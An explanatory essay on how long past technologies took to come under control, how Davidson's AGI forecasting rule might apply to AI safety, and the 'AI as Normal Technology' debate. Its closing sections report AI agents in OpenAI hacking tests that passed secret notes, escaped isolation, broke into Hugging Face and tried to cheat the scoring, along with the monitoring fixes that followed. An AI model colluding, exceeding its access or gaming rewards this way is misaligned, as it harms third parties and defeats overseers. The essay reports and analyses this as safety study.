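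The median time from the start to an established field was 25 years. First trials in people came at 28 or 29 years and approval at 36. Since the trials and the approval process took a median of eight years, nearly four-fifths of the wait came before any patient received the drug. Regulators approved none of these drugs before its field was established. Drugs whose trials began after that point took an average of 8.5 years to get through trials and approval, compared with 11.5 for drugs whose trials began earlier. McNamee and colleagues caution that the figures do not prove cause and effect, so they do not establish that companies should wait until a field matures. The sample contains only approved drugs, so it does not show how many early attempts failed, or whether they failed because they were early.

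Much of the difference between such studies comes from where they start counting. One study, cited by McNamee and colleagues, counted from the paper that identified a drug's target or first promising compound, and found a median of 22 years for new types of drug. Such papers appeared, on average, about 12 years after what McNamee and colleagues define as the start of serious research. Counting from that earlier point, *Modeling timelines for translational science in cancer* (McNamee and Ledley, 2017) found an average of 44 years to approval for cancer drugs.

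The figure people quote most often is 17 years, supposedly the time from medical research to practice. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed 23 papers on such delays and found that three groups had arrived at 17 by measuring different things. One group added up separate studies of the stages between original research and its use by doctors. Another traced the research behind advances in newborn care back through four generations of papers. The third found that drugs took at most 17 years to get from discovery to sale, and typically 12. Morris and colleagues suspect that the figures agree partly because old records and citation indexes only go back so far, which makes longer delays hard to detect.

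A short delay can mean that doctors adopted a treatment before there was evidence that it worked. Morris and colleagues mention that doctors widely gave heart-attack patients the drug lidocaine as a preventive measure for 25 years without such evidence. Some of the delay in medicine is time spent finding out whether a treatment is safe and effective, and none of these averages separates that time from wasted time.

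### Adoption across countries

Economists often say that new technologies take about 45 years to spread. That figure comes from *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010), which studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. The 2008 draft gave 47 years, which people still quote. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) found 42 years for 25 technologies in 139 countries, and *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) found 41 years for 31 technologies.

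These studies measure the time from a technology's invention to its arrival in the average country. Records of the first telephone or tractor in each country are often missing, so economists infer the arrival date from how use grew afterward. Use of a technology climbs steeply just after it arrives and then more gently, so a country where the curve is still steep probably started late. Because the average includes many poor countries, a technology could spread through the United States within five years and still have an average lag of forty. The lag also doesn't measure how much people use the technology once they have it. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use technologies about half as intensively as rich ones do.

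### The wait before invention

Some inventions may also have come later than they could have. Brian Potter, who writes about the history of technology, used the language model Claude to estimate how much earlier each of a wide range of inventions was possible. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) reports that most could not have come much sooner. Powered flight needed a light, powerful engine, which did not exist until about 1880, so the earliest feasible date was the late 1880s, about 15 years before the Wright brothers flew. By that estimate, most of the 94 years between the principle of the airplane and the first flight were spent waiting for a suitable engine. Counting from the first feasible date instead would cut aircraft's time to controlled use from 173 years to about 95.

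Potter also found exceptions, including the stethoscope, general anesthesia and reinforced concrete, which people could have invented much earlier. These dates are a model's judgments about things that never happened, and hindsight makes any invention look easier than it was. Potter has published the prompt and all the answers, so historians can check them. An older example on Marginal Revolution, the randomized clinical trial, is especially relevant to safety. It is now the main way to find out whether a treatment works, and it needed no new machine, so some of the delay in bringing medicine under control may have been avoidable.

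| Study | Count starts | Count ends | Typical length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues | First description of a treatment | Famous claim that it works | 24 years |
| McNamee and colleagues | Start of serious research on a drug's target | American approval | 36 years |
| Comin and Hobijn | Invention | Arrival in the average country | 45 years |
| Potter | First date an invention was possible | Invention | Short for most inventions |

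Only the drug study ends at anything like controlled use, and none of the four studies measures the time between use and control. The 45-year adoption lag is therefore not evidence that safety takes 45 years.

### Korzekwa's four patterns

Technologies may improve more regularly than they become safe. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022) describes four patterns noticed during research at AI Impacts. One is that the first version of a technology is usually almost useless. The first telegraph cable across the Atlantic, for example, took a day to send a short message and failed after three weeks. Another is that improvement then speeds up. The intensity of the strongest artificial light doubled about every ten years from 1800 to 1945, but after the laser was invented in 1960, it doubled every six months for more than 15 years.

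The other two patterns concern the period before a breakthrough. Lesser-known advances tend to come shortly before the famous one, as two other ways of making fertilizer from nitrogen in the air did before the Haber process. Experts also usually disagree about what will work until the breakthrough comes. For example, few of the researchers racing to build a laser expected the winning design to succeed.

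Korzekwa had not tested the patterns rigorously and thought there was a roughly 50 percent chance that at least one of them was mostly wrong. The examples came mainly from a search for sudden jumps in technology, which favored inventions whose progress is easy to measure. The atomic bomb is the clearest exception to the first pattern. Its material was so scarce and the war so urgent that engineers solved many practical problems before testing anything. Computer chips are an exception to the second pattern, since they improved at a steady pace through several changes in the underlying technology.

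The patterns also depend on what counts as a first version. Inventors in antiquity made steam-powered toys, and Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, but steam locomotives came about a century after that. Some technologies have no clear moment of arrival. The first glass contact lenses, in 1888, were bearable for a couple of hours, and each later kind was a little less uncomfortable. After a demonstration of machine translation in 1954, its developers expected to solve the problem within three to five years, but the translations stayed poor for half a century and then improved dramatically once developers switched to neural networks. These cases don't support a sweeping conclusion about AI, because they include a precedent for almost any forecast.

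If the second pattern holds, it is bad for safety, because a technology would gain power fastest just after people start using it, when the cases in the first table were still decades from control.

### Whether the delays are shrinking

Adoption has probably become much faster, though the size of the change is less certain. Fink and colleagues found that the average lag between invention and adoption fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 for those invented after 2000. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, found that countries' use of technologies developed since 1925 has converged three times as fast as their use of older ones. However, a technology invented in 2005 could not have shown a 50-year lag by 2025, so the average for recent technologies leaves out countries that will adopt them very late, unless researchers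 correct for this. The newer technologies are also mostly digital or renewable energy, and some of them, such as mobile apps, need far less construction than older ones such as railways.

In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks argues that software typically takes 20 years or more to spread widely, even though extra copies cost nothing, because businesses are slow to change how they work. He thinks a technology needs more than 50 years of large-scale use to reshape the world's economy. He bases these numbers on his long experience in robotics, not on a sample. They are compatible with a 15-year lag in arrival, since a technology has arrived in a country once it has a few early users there, before it spreads widely.

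Testing drugs in people shows no sign of having become much faster over two decades. Among the studies that Morris and colleagues reviewed, one from 1991 put the time from first trials to approval at 8.2 years and one from 2003 put it at 7.5. For drugs approved from 2010 to 2014, the average was 9.4 years. The samples differ, so these figures do not prove that testing slowed down.

An emergency can shorten the process greatly. In 2020 *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* asked how a vaccine might take 17 months when medical research supposedly takes 17 years. British regulators authorized one that December, less than 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. The vaccine's makers could draw on decades of earlier research, and so many people were catching the virus that trials gave clear results within months. But rare side effects, such as inflammation of the heart,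 became apparent only after millions of people had received the vaccines.

The nine cases offer little evidence that the gap between first use and control is shrinking. The gap was 32 years for nuclear weapons, first used in 1945, and 33 years for gene therapy, first used in 1990. Recombinant DNA had no gap, but software has been in use since 1951 and is still not under control. Counting only technologies that have come under control would again make recent ones seem quicker to control than they are, because a technology first used in 1990 cannot yet have had a gap of more than 36 years.

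## How forecasters turn these histories into probabilities for AI

Past technologies took a median of 70 years to come under control. A forecaster needs a rule to turn such durations into the probability that AI will reach a given milestone by a particular year. Davidson worked one out for his 2021 forecast of AGI, and the same arithmetic can be tried on AI safety.

He deliberately ignored what AI systems could do. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and had since heard only how many people worked on AI, how much computing power they used, and that they had not yet built AGI. He concluded that this person should see about an 8 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

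### Laplace's rule and its absurd early odds

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. Dividing sunrises by days gives 100 percent, which is plainly too confident after only three days. Laplace assumed that the sun has the same chance of rising each day, and that before the first day every value of that chance is equally likely. The answer then comes out as if the observer had already seen one success and one failure:

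chance of success next time = (successes + 1) ÷ (trials + 2)

For AGI, each year of research can count as a trial. The 64 years from 1956 to 2020 were all failures, so the chance of success in the next year is 1/66. The chance of failing for 16 more years is

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 ≈ 0.80

which leaves a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2036.

The same rule, however, gives absurd results for the early years. With no trials yet, the formula gives 1/2, so the researchers who met at Dartmouth in 1956 should have expected a 50 percent chance of building AGI within a year and a 91 percent chance within ten. Counting months instead of years would have raised the ten-year figure to 99 percent, although nothing about AI would have changed.

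Laplace's rule gives too high a chance of success because the only evidence against success it includes is the record of failures so far. People knew before 1956 that very ambitious research rarely succeeds in its first year. A forecast that leaves this out starts too high and is still too high after 64 failures. Davidson finds the same mistake in the popular rule of thumb that whatever has lasted a certain time will probably last about that long again. For example, someone who applied this rule to a month-old building would expect it to be demolished in about another month.

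### The four inputs

Davidson kept the yearly trials but let the forecaster choose four things that Laplace's rule fixes or takes for granted.

The most important input is the first-trial probability, the chance of success in the first year of effort. Laplace's rule sets it at 1/2, while Davidson's central choice is 1/300.

Another input, the number of virtual successes, sets how firmly the forecaster holds that first estimate. These are imaginary successes that the forecaster counts before the real trials begin, like the one in Laplace's rule. If the first-trial probability is 1/X and there are v virtual successes, then after n failures

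chance of success next time = 1 ÷ (X + n/v)

Suppose the first estimate of the annual chance of success is 1/100, and a century passes without success. The estimate then falls to 1/1,100 with a tenth of a virtual success, 1/200 with one, and 1/110 with ten. Davidson thought the drop to 1/1,100 too drastic and the drop to 1/110 too small, and preferred to use between a half and one virtual success.

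The forecaster also has to choose when to start counting failures and what to treat as one trial. Davidson mostly started in 1956 and at first used each calendar year as a trial.

With one virtual success, the formula for several years is simple. After n failures, the chance of failing next year is (X + n − 1)/(X + n). Multiplying this by the corresponding fractions for later years cancels nearly everything, as it did for Laplace's rule. The chance of at least one success in the next m years is

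1 − (X + n − 1) ÷ (X + n + m − 1)

For AGI by 2036, X is 300, n is 64 and m is 16:

1 − 363/379 ≈ 0.042

or about 4 percent. This is the basic result, which he then raised to 8 percent by counting trials in other ways.

A first-trial probability of 1/X also means even odds of success within the first X − 1 years. Someone who chose 1/300 in 1956 would have expected to wait 299 years, with a very wide margin of error. Sixty-four years of failure would not surprise them and would lower their yearly probability only from 1/300 to 1/364. Davidson concluded that decades of failed attempts are weak evidence against AGI arriving soon. A forecaster who uses this method and gives AGI a very low chance of arriving soon must have been very pessimistic from the start.

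For the same reason, the start date matters little when the first-trial probability is low. Moving it from 1956 to 2000, when machines with roughly the computing power of a brain first became affordable, raises the forecast from 4.2 to 4.8 percent. One could also argue for a much earlier start, because people have been trying to automate their work since ancient times. Davidson used population, economic growth or technological progress to give ancient years less weight, since technology advanced far more slowly then. The seven thousand years before 1956 then count as between 139 and 220 trials, and the forecast is near 3 percent. Counting every year since 5000 BC as a full trial would lower it to 0.2 percent.

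The first-trial probability is easy to confuse with the forecast it produces. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a helpful visual guide to the model, gives Davidson's first-trial probability as 4 percent, but that figure is his basic forecast for 2036. A first-trial probability of 4 percent would have produced a forecast of about 15 percent.

### Where one in 300 comes from

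Any event belongs to many reference classes, so Davidson used four and asked what each implied about the first year of AI research.

| Reference class | First-trial probability it suggests | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000, with estimates of 1/300 and 1/50 | Such fields have often succeeded within a century |
| Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 | Higher odds for about ten such projects would predict too many revolutions per decade |
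| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | There may have been only two in history |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Mathematicians solve an open conjecture at roughly this yearly rate |

The conjectures have the best data, but Davidson considered them the least informative class because proving a theorem is not much like building AGI. He relied most on the ambitious technologies and listed their histories in a supplement, *Don’t rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, whose dates give eleven intervals.

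| From | To | Years |
|---|---|---|
| First commercial steam engine, 1712 | Steam provides 80 percent of US power, 1860 | 148 |
| First solar panel, 1881 | Solar panels provide 2.6 percent of the world's electricity, 2017 | 136 |
| Components of DNA unknown, 1927 | Biologists can read, make and edit DNA, 2020 | 93 |
| Lavoisier's list of chemical elements, 1789 | Mendeleev's periodic table, 1871 | 82 |
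| Electrification of the US and Britain begins, 1880 | Electrification ends, 1960 | 80 |
| Electrons unknown, 1895 | Standard model of particle physics, 1970 | 75 |
| First general-purpose digital computer, 1945 | Three billion internet users, 2015 | 70 |
| No controlled powered flight, 1900 | Moon landing and jumbo jet, 1969 | 69 |
| Mostly folk remedies for infections, 1900 | Most of today's classes of antibiotic, 1962 | 62 |
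| Components of DNA unknown, 1927 | Biologists understand how DNA specifies proteins, 1957 | 30 |
| Strong nuclear force unknown, 1930 | Atomic bomb, 1945 | 15 |

The median is 75 years and the mean 78. Taken at face value, these figures suggest a first-trial probability between 1/100 and 1/50. Davidson then lowered it, partly because AGI may be harder than anything on the list and might consist of thousands of separate systems that each need their own breakthrough. His conservative estimate of 1/300 gives AI researchers a 25 percent chance of success in their first hundred years. His lower bound of 1/3,000 gives them a 3 percent chance over the same period, and he thought it overconfident to use a lower figure for a serious field whose goal most experts consider feasible.

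These histories fit their reference class loosely, because most of the end points are places where a historian might choose to stop, not goals that a field had announced in advance. Nobody selling steam engines in 1712 was trying to power the United States, and nobody in 1895 had set out to write the standard model. *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying* concedes that explicit goals may succeed less often than open-ended exploration. The intervals also end in discovery or widespread use, so they don't measure how long it took to make anything safe.

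Davidson called all four arguments fairly weak and thought a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. For this input, which affects the result more than any other, he favored a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100. That range gives a probability of between 1.5 and 9 percent for AGI by 2036.

### Counting researchers and computing power

Davidson also tried defining a trial as a 1 percent increase in the total years researchers have spent on AI, because a calendar year counts the same whether ten people or ten thousand are working in the field.

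He used percentages because of a common economic model of research, in which the level of technology, A, depends on the total research done so far, R:

A = k × Rᵐ

Here k and m are constants. If m is 2, 1 percent more research raises the level of technology by about 2 percent, whether the field is young or old. A thousand researcher-years therefore achieve much less in a large field than in a small one. Davidson assumed that each 1 percent increase in the level of technology has the same unknown chance of producing AGI.

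If AI research had grown at 4.3 percent a year, the average for American research since 1930, this method would give the same answer as counting calendar years. But the number of AI papers had been growing at about 11 percent. At that rate, each year contains about two and a half times as many trials as a year in a typical field. The 64 years of failure count as roughly 159 ordinary years, and the next 16 count as 40:

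40 ÷ (300 + 159 + 40 − 1) ≈ 0.08

The forecast doubles to 8 percent rather than rising by the full factor of two and a half, because faster growth also means researchers had already failed more often.

Davidson's estimate rises further when he defines a trial as a 1 percent increase in the most computation anyone has used to train an AI system. The price of computation had fallen about a hundred-billion-fold since 1956, and he expected it to fall another hundredfold by 2036. The largest training run in 2020, for the language model GPT-3, cost about $4.6 million. For the largest run by 2036, he considered a cautious case of $100 million and an aggressive case of $100 billion.

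He still needed to convert doublings of computation into doublings of research. One estimate came from OpenAI's finding that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a standard image-recognition task 44-fold in seven years. That is about five and a half doublings, while total research on AI doubled roughly once. So he treated five doublings of computation as equal to one doubling of research, which gave 7 percent in the cautious case and 13 percent in the aggressive one.

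He based his other estimates on biology. One assumes even odds of AGI once a training run uses as much computation as a human brain performs by the age of 30. Another assumes even odds once a run uses as much as all animal nervous systems have performed during evolution, and includes only failures since developers could afford to run something like a human brain for two weeks. Developers had passed that starting point only recently, so there were few failures to count and the forecast was higher. Davidson averaged these estimates with one from a method that spreads the chance evenly across tenfold increases in computation, and arrived at 15 percent.

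| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% |
| 1 percent more research in total | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1 percent more computation in the largest training run | 2% | 15% | 22% |

For his final forecast, Davidson gave each way of counting 30 percent of the weight and reserved 10 percent for the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then shifted weight away from the versions that had assigned the highest probability to AGI before 2020. This produced an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20 percent chance by 2100. Pessimistic choices for all the inputs gave 1 and 5 percent, and optimistic choices gave 18 and 35 percent.

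With that adjustment, great optimism at the start can, oddly, produce a lower forecast later. Suppose a forecaster in 1956 thinks there is a 20 percent chance that AGI is impossible. If the first-trial probability is 1/100, the years of failure raise that chance to 29 percent, and the forecast for 2036 is 6.3 percent. If the first-trial probability is 1/10, the chance that AGI is impossible rises to 67 percent, because a task that easy should have been finished long ago, and the forecast is 5.9 percent.

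### Objections and replies

Three academics reviewed Davidson's report before publication. *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020), by the economist Robin Hanson, opens by contrasting mathematical papers that state their assumptions at the start with those that scatter them through the text. Davidson's report is long and makes many assumptions, but a reader short of time can learn most of what matters by checking the first-trial probability.

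That number comes mainly from a list of successes, which leaves out failed research programs. *Don’t rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying* admits this and divides the estimate by three to compensate. It also argues that the bias is smaller than it looks, because a year counts as a trial only if a serious field keeps working throughout it, and researchers tend to abandon hopeless projects.

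The factor of three was a guess. The 2003 study that followed up promising medical discoveries allows a rough check. It found that about 5 percent had led to a licensed treatment after twenty years. The formula matches that rate if the first-trial probability is about 1/380, which is close to 1/300. The agreement may be luck, since a new drug is a much smaller goal than AGI, but it suggests that his correction was not far too small.

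The model also makes the first year of research the most likely year for success, which is plainly wrong because nobody could have built AGI in 1957. Davidson addressed this with a version in which researchers must finish several independent parts to build AGI. Success is then very unlikely in the early years and more likely later. If the chance of success in the first century stays at about 25 percent, the forecast for 2036 rises from 4.2 percent with one part to 5.4 percent with two and 6.9 percent with a hundred.

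This reply works only for a forecaster who has no idea how many parts remain. Davidson also calculated the forecast for someone who knows that several are still missing. Even with Laplace's generous first-trial probability of 1/2 for each part, two unsolved parts reduce the forecast for 2036 from 20 percent to 4 percent, and three reduce it to 0.8 percent. He left this out of the main forecast because it requires a judgment about how far AI has come. Someone who believes, as "Electric Bacilli" argues, that several fundamental ideas are missing has good reason to go lower than 8 percent. But the drop is this steep only if solving one part doesn't help with the others, which seems unlikely.

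Another complaint is that the choice of trial is arbitrary. Davidson can make the forecast the same whether a trial is a month or a year by first choosing the chance of success over a longer period, say 10 percent in the first 20 years, and then calculating the first-trial probability from it. A month then gets a smaller chance than a year. Choosing between years, researchers and computation is harder. That choice moves the central estimate from 4 percent to 15 percent, and he based his equal weights on intuition.

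Critics might also worry that a rule like this gives respectable odds to anything, including turning lead into gold by alchemy. Davidson answered that the inputs would differ, because alchemists started much earlier, hardly anyone is still trying, and the goal should start with a much higher probability of being impossible. That is a fair defense of the formula, but it also means that the resulting odds depend almost entirely on the choice of inputs.

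### What AI itself has added since 2021

Davidson's 8 percent forecast is now out of date. He calculated that if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, his forecast for 2036 should fall to 4.6 percent, mostly because fewer years would remain. In the basic version, which counts each calendar year without AGI as a failure, going from 64 failures to 69 lowers the yearly chance only from 1/364 to 1/369.

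A forecaster today would do better to look at the AI systems themselves than to keep counting the years of research without AGI. Davidson said that for some people, the evidence he had excluded from his model was the most important available. In 2021 that evidence was mixed. AI systems were nowhere near being able to run a company, write a novel or do scientific research, which made AGI within a few years less likely than the model implied. But AI experts in surveys gave higher probabilities of AGI in the coming decades than he did, as did his colleague Ajeya Cotra, who studied how much computation it might need.

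Some of that evidence has since changed a great deal. The cautious spending assumption was that the most expensive training run would cost $100 million by 2036, but companies had passed that figure by 2025. Language models have become much better at mathematics and programming, and biologists have used an AI model to design working viruses. A forecasting model that uses only the fact that AGI has not yet arrived leaves out all of these changes.

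How far such evidence should move a forecast depends on how much more likely it would be if AGI were near than if it were far off. The calculation uses odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

new odds = old odds × how many times likelier the evidence is if AGI is near

A probability of 4.6 percent is odds of about 0.048. If the progress since 2021 is ten times likelier in a world where AGI arrives by 2036 than in one where it doesn't, the new odds are 0.48, or a probability of 32 percent. The factor of ten is invented, but even a moderate factor affects the result much more than the differences between steam engines and solar panels that went into the original estimate. People who think language models are a dead end would choose a factor close to one and stay near 5 percent.

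Recent progress seems strong enough that a forecaster should now give it more weight than the prior, the estimate made before considering that progress. The prior is still a useful check on confidence. Moving from a prior of 4.6 percent to 90 percent would require evidence nearly 190 times more likely to appear if AGI is near than if it is not. Impressive test results may not be that decisive, because they could also appear if the last few obstacles take decades to overcome.

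### The same rule applied to safety

Davidson designed his framework for research projects whose difficulty is deeply uncertain, and making AI safe is one such project. His first-trial probability does not apply to AI safety, because he derived it from histories of discovery and use. The following estimate is therefore only an illustration.

Assume that serious work on AI safety began in 2010, and that a demanding field has about even odds of reaching its goal within three decades. That makes X 30. By 2026 there have been 16 years without success, so the chance of success in the next five years is

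1 − (30 + 16 − 1) ÷ (30 + 16 + 5 − 1) = 1 − 45/50 = 0.10

or 10 percent. Neither the start date nor the three decades comes from a study, and changing them changes the answer. In the table, an X of 71 corresponds to the 70-year median for the nine technologies, and 300 to Davidson's central choice for AGI.

| X | Work began in 2000 | Work began in 2010 | Work began in 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 17% | 21% |
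| 30 | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| 71 | 5% | 5% | 6% |
| 300 | 2% | 2% | 2% |

The choice of X affects the forecast much more than the start date does, as it did for AGI. If X is 30 and work began in 2010, the chance of success won't reach 50% for another 45 years. That wait grows by a year with every further year of failure, because each one makes the problem look slightly harder.

Counting trials by the amount of research done instead of by years would raise the estimate. If AI safety has grown as fast relative to a typical field as Davidson assumed for AI, its 16 years so far would count as about 40 and the next five as about 12. The estimate would then be roughly 15 percent. If AI systems did much of the research themselves, trials could accumulate even faster.

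More seriously, the rule needs a clear record of failures. Everyone would probably notice if a company built a machine that could do any intellectual job. There may be no equally clear moment when AI becomes safe, since a system that has behaved well so far might still fail in a situation nobody has tested. A forecaster could count a success that later turns out to be a failure, as de Havilland's engineers did with the Comet's cabin.

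The start date also depends on whether researchers can learn enough from weaker systems. If they can't, the years since 2010 hardly count, and the first trial begins when transformative AI arrives. With X still at 30, the chance of success in the first five years after its arrival would be 5/34, or about 15 percent. That is higher than the original 10 percent, but people would already be living with the technology during those five years.

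## Whether AI developers can learn from failures as earlier engineers did

Researchers can start making powerful AI safe before it arrives only if the failures of weaker systems teach them something useful. Aircraft engineers learned a great deal from the Comet crashes, but only because the aircraft failed while the design could still change, someone noticed, the people who could fix it survived, and their repair worked. LeCun's argument that engineers will refine AI until it is safe requires the same four conditions to hold for AI.

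Developers in older fields did not always discover failures quickly or fix them on the first attempt. The leukemias caused by early gene therapy took years to appear, and de Havilland's first repairs to the Comet did not fix the weakness in its cabin. People have always survived to make further repairs, but that is weak evidence that they always will, because if a technology had killed everyone, nobody would be left to record it.

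Survival matters more when a technology needs many corrections. If each of the 645 fatal jet accidents in Boeing's records had carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that ended all further learning, the chance of getting through them all would have been

0.999^645 ≈ 0.52

or about even.

### Whether slow adoption leaves time for repairs

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that AI will spread slowly enough for people to correct its faults. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes inventing AI methods from developing products and from people deciding to use those products. A sudden improvement in methods does not change how people work equally suddenly, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect the largest effects to take decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies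 too, so calling AI "normal" does not mean they think it is unimportant.

Electricity is their main precedent. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little to raise measured productivity. Factory owners at first replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and changed nothing else. The gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor around the flow of work, which also meant training workers differently and giving them more freedom. The effects of steam had also come slowly. American farmers and merchants were using more horses in 1860 than before the railroads, because they still had to carry goods to and from the station.

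Narayanan and Kapoor think adoption is slowest where mistakes do the most harm. They collected about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behavior, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still relied on statistical methods that were decades old. More complex systems are harder to check before use. Epic, a medical software company, sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests, then missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is little help in warning a doctor who has not yet spotted the infection.

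Testing in the real world also takes time. The program AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human by playing against itself for a few hours, whereas self-driving cars took more than two decades because each round of practice on the road put people at risk. Narayanan and Kapoor expect dangerous systems to fail early for the same reason. They give the example of a robot sent to get paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips, its owners will shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusts it with an important decision.

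The figures on use mostly support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI is spreading slowly through the economy. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. In *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan cited a review by the journalist Derek Thompson that found ordinary economic growth, unemployment below 5 percent, and rising employment and wages even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable. These totals fit slow adoption, but there could still be rapid change in a few occupations, and the totals do not measure how many risky decisions firms have handed to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor say the figure to watch is how fast people adopt AI for consequential tasks.

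The thesis of AI as Normal Technology depends much less on how good the newest model is. The newsletter of the same name said that readers who had warmed to the thesis after GPT-5, a disappointing model, might have misunderstood it. By the same reasoning, an impressive model does not refute the thesis.

The spread of electric motors depended on how fast people could redesign factories to use them. An AI able to learn a job by itself, as a new employee does, might spread in months, where older machines took decades. Current systems still depend heavily on people to fit them into a business, but if that changed, electricity would be a much weaker precedent for AI.

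Kapoor and Narayanan also accept that slow adoption does not slow attackers. A criminal does not have to retrain a workforce before using AI to break into a hospital's computers. They argue that society can strengthen its defenses. Programs that search software for flaws have outperformed unaided humans for years, and although anyone can download them, they have helped defenders more than attackers. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the first internet worms briefly gave attackers a large advantage, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended today. Their argument is reasonable for attacks that defenders can recover from, but it depends on public spending that they say governments have been slow to provide.

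*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it isn't evidence against the essay. A failure at OpenAI that summer is a better test. Narayanan and Kapoor expect most of the danger to come from AI that people have put to use, but this failure involved a model that nobody outside the company was using.

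### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The tests used agents, programs in which a language model takes actions on a computer. The agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), but the date Hugging Face shut the agents out comes from 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*.

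| Date | Event | Time from the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves the first unauthorized note for other agents | 60 days before |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees such notes and forbidden internet access | About 45 days before |
| July 5 | OpenAI's security team responds to an outage the agents caused | 6 days before |
| July 8 | OpenAI restores the system, and agents get out again | 3 days before |
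| July 11 | Agents break into Hugging Face | – |
| July 13 | Hugging Face locks them out | 2 days after |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the break-in | 5 days after |
| July 19 | An alert at OpenAI prompts an investigation | 8 days after |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses that its agents were responsible | 10 days after |
| August 26 | OpenAI and outside investigators publish their reports | 46 days after |

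The victim noticed the problem before OpenAI did, and the eight-day delay understates how slow OpenAI was to detect it. One of its own teams had seen warning signs more than seven weeks before the alert, but the leaders who handled the July 5 outage did not know how significant those signs were. *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (Forlini, 2026) reported these earlier signs in early August. The warning from an airliner's near miss outside Washington in 1974 also failed to reach the people who needed it, but at OpenAI those people worked for the same company as the team that had seen the signs.

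OpenAI's first repair failed much as de Havilland's did. The security team closed one route the agents had used, removed the passwords they had found and rebuilt the damaged system. It then let the tests resume without understanding that agents had been cooperating and reaching the internet for weeks. The agents found another way out on the day the rebuilt system came back.

The damage was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to some internal data and several credentials, and no sign of tampering with the models it offers the public. OpenAI said its customers' data was unaffected. But safeguards were only partly responsible for limiting the damage. About 700 agents took part in the attack, according to 80,000 Hours, and most of them stopped at once early on July 12, for reasons nobody knows. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

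The investigation found plausible causes. The agents were trying to cheat on a set of 898 hacking tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Training had rewarded persistence and, in some cases, cheating, so agents facing an apparently impossible task tried riskier and riskier methods. Most already had the answer they needed but kept attacking for days because they wrongly believed the scoring program would also check how they had found it.

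Narayanan and Kapoor had discussed this kind of failure a year earlier, using the example of a program that was supposed to win a boat race but learned to circle one spot, collecting points. They predicted that in messy real-world settings, agents trained this way would be more ineffective than dangerous. The agents in July were both dangerous and ineffective, since they broke into another company and gained nothing on their test. They also took access that nobody had given them, so they never had to earn anyone's trust with small errands before doing something consequential, as the paperclip robot would.

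### What OpenAI repaired and who checked

Much of what could have prevented the breach already existed. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but it had not run them on these tests. It had also left out the instructions and controls it uses in its public products. When it added the instructions and software from ChatGPT in a later experiment, the models' tendency to attack the systems around them fell more than a hundredfold.

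OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, but OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident, so they should detect a similar failure but may miss a different one.

OpenAI now requires such monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in training or tests. After the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also training models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from other agents that lack the authority to give them.

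OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a type of training, for its latest models intended for release, and moved staff to security and safety work. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when it published its account. *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (Kahn, 2026) notes that Anthropic, a competitor, also temporarily paused some training. These pauses show that AI companies will accept costly delays after a scare. They differ from the grounding of an airliner because each company chose for itself what to stop and what evidence it needed before restarting. OpenAI expects other companies' models to have similar abilities soon, and it cannot repair those models.

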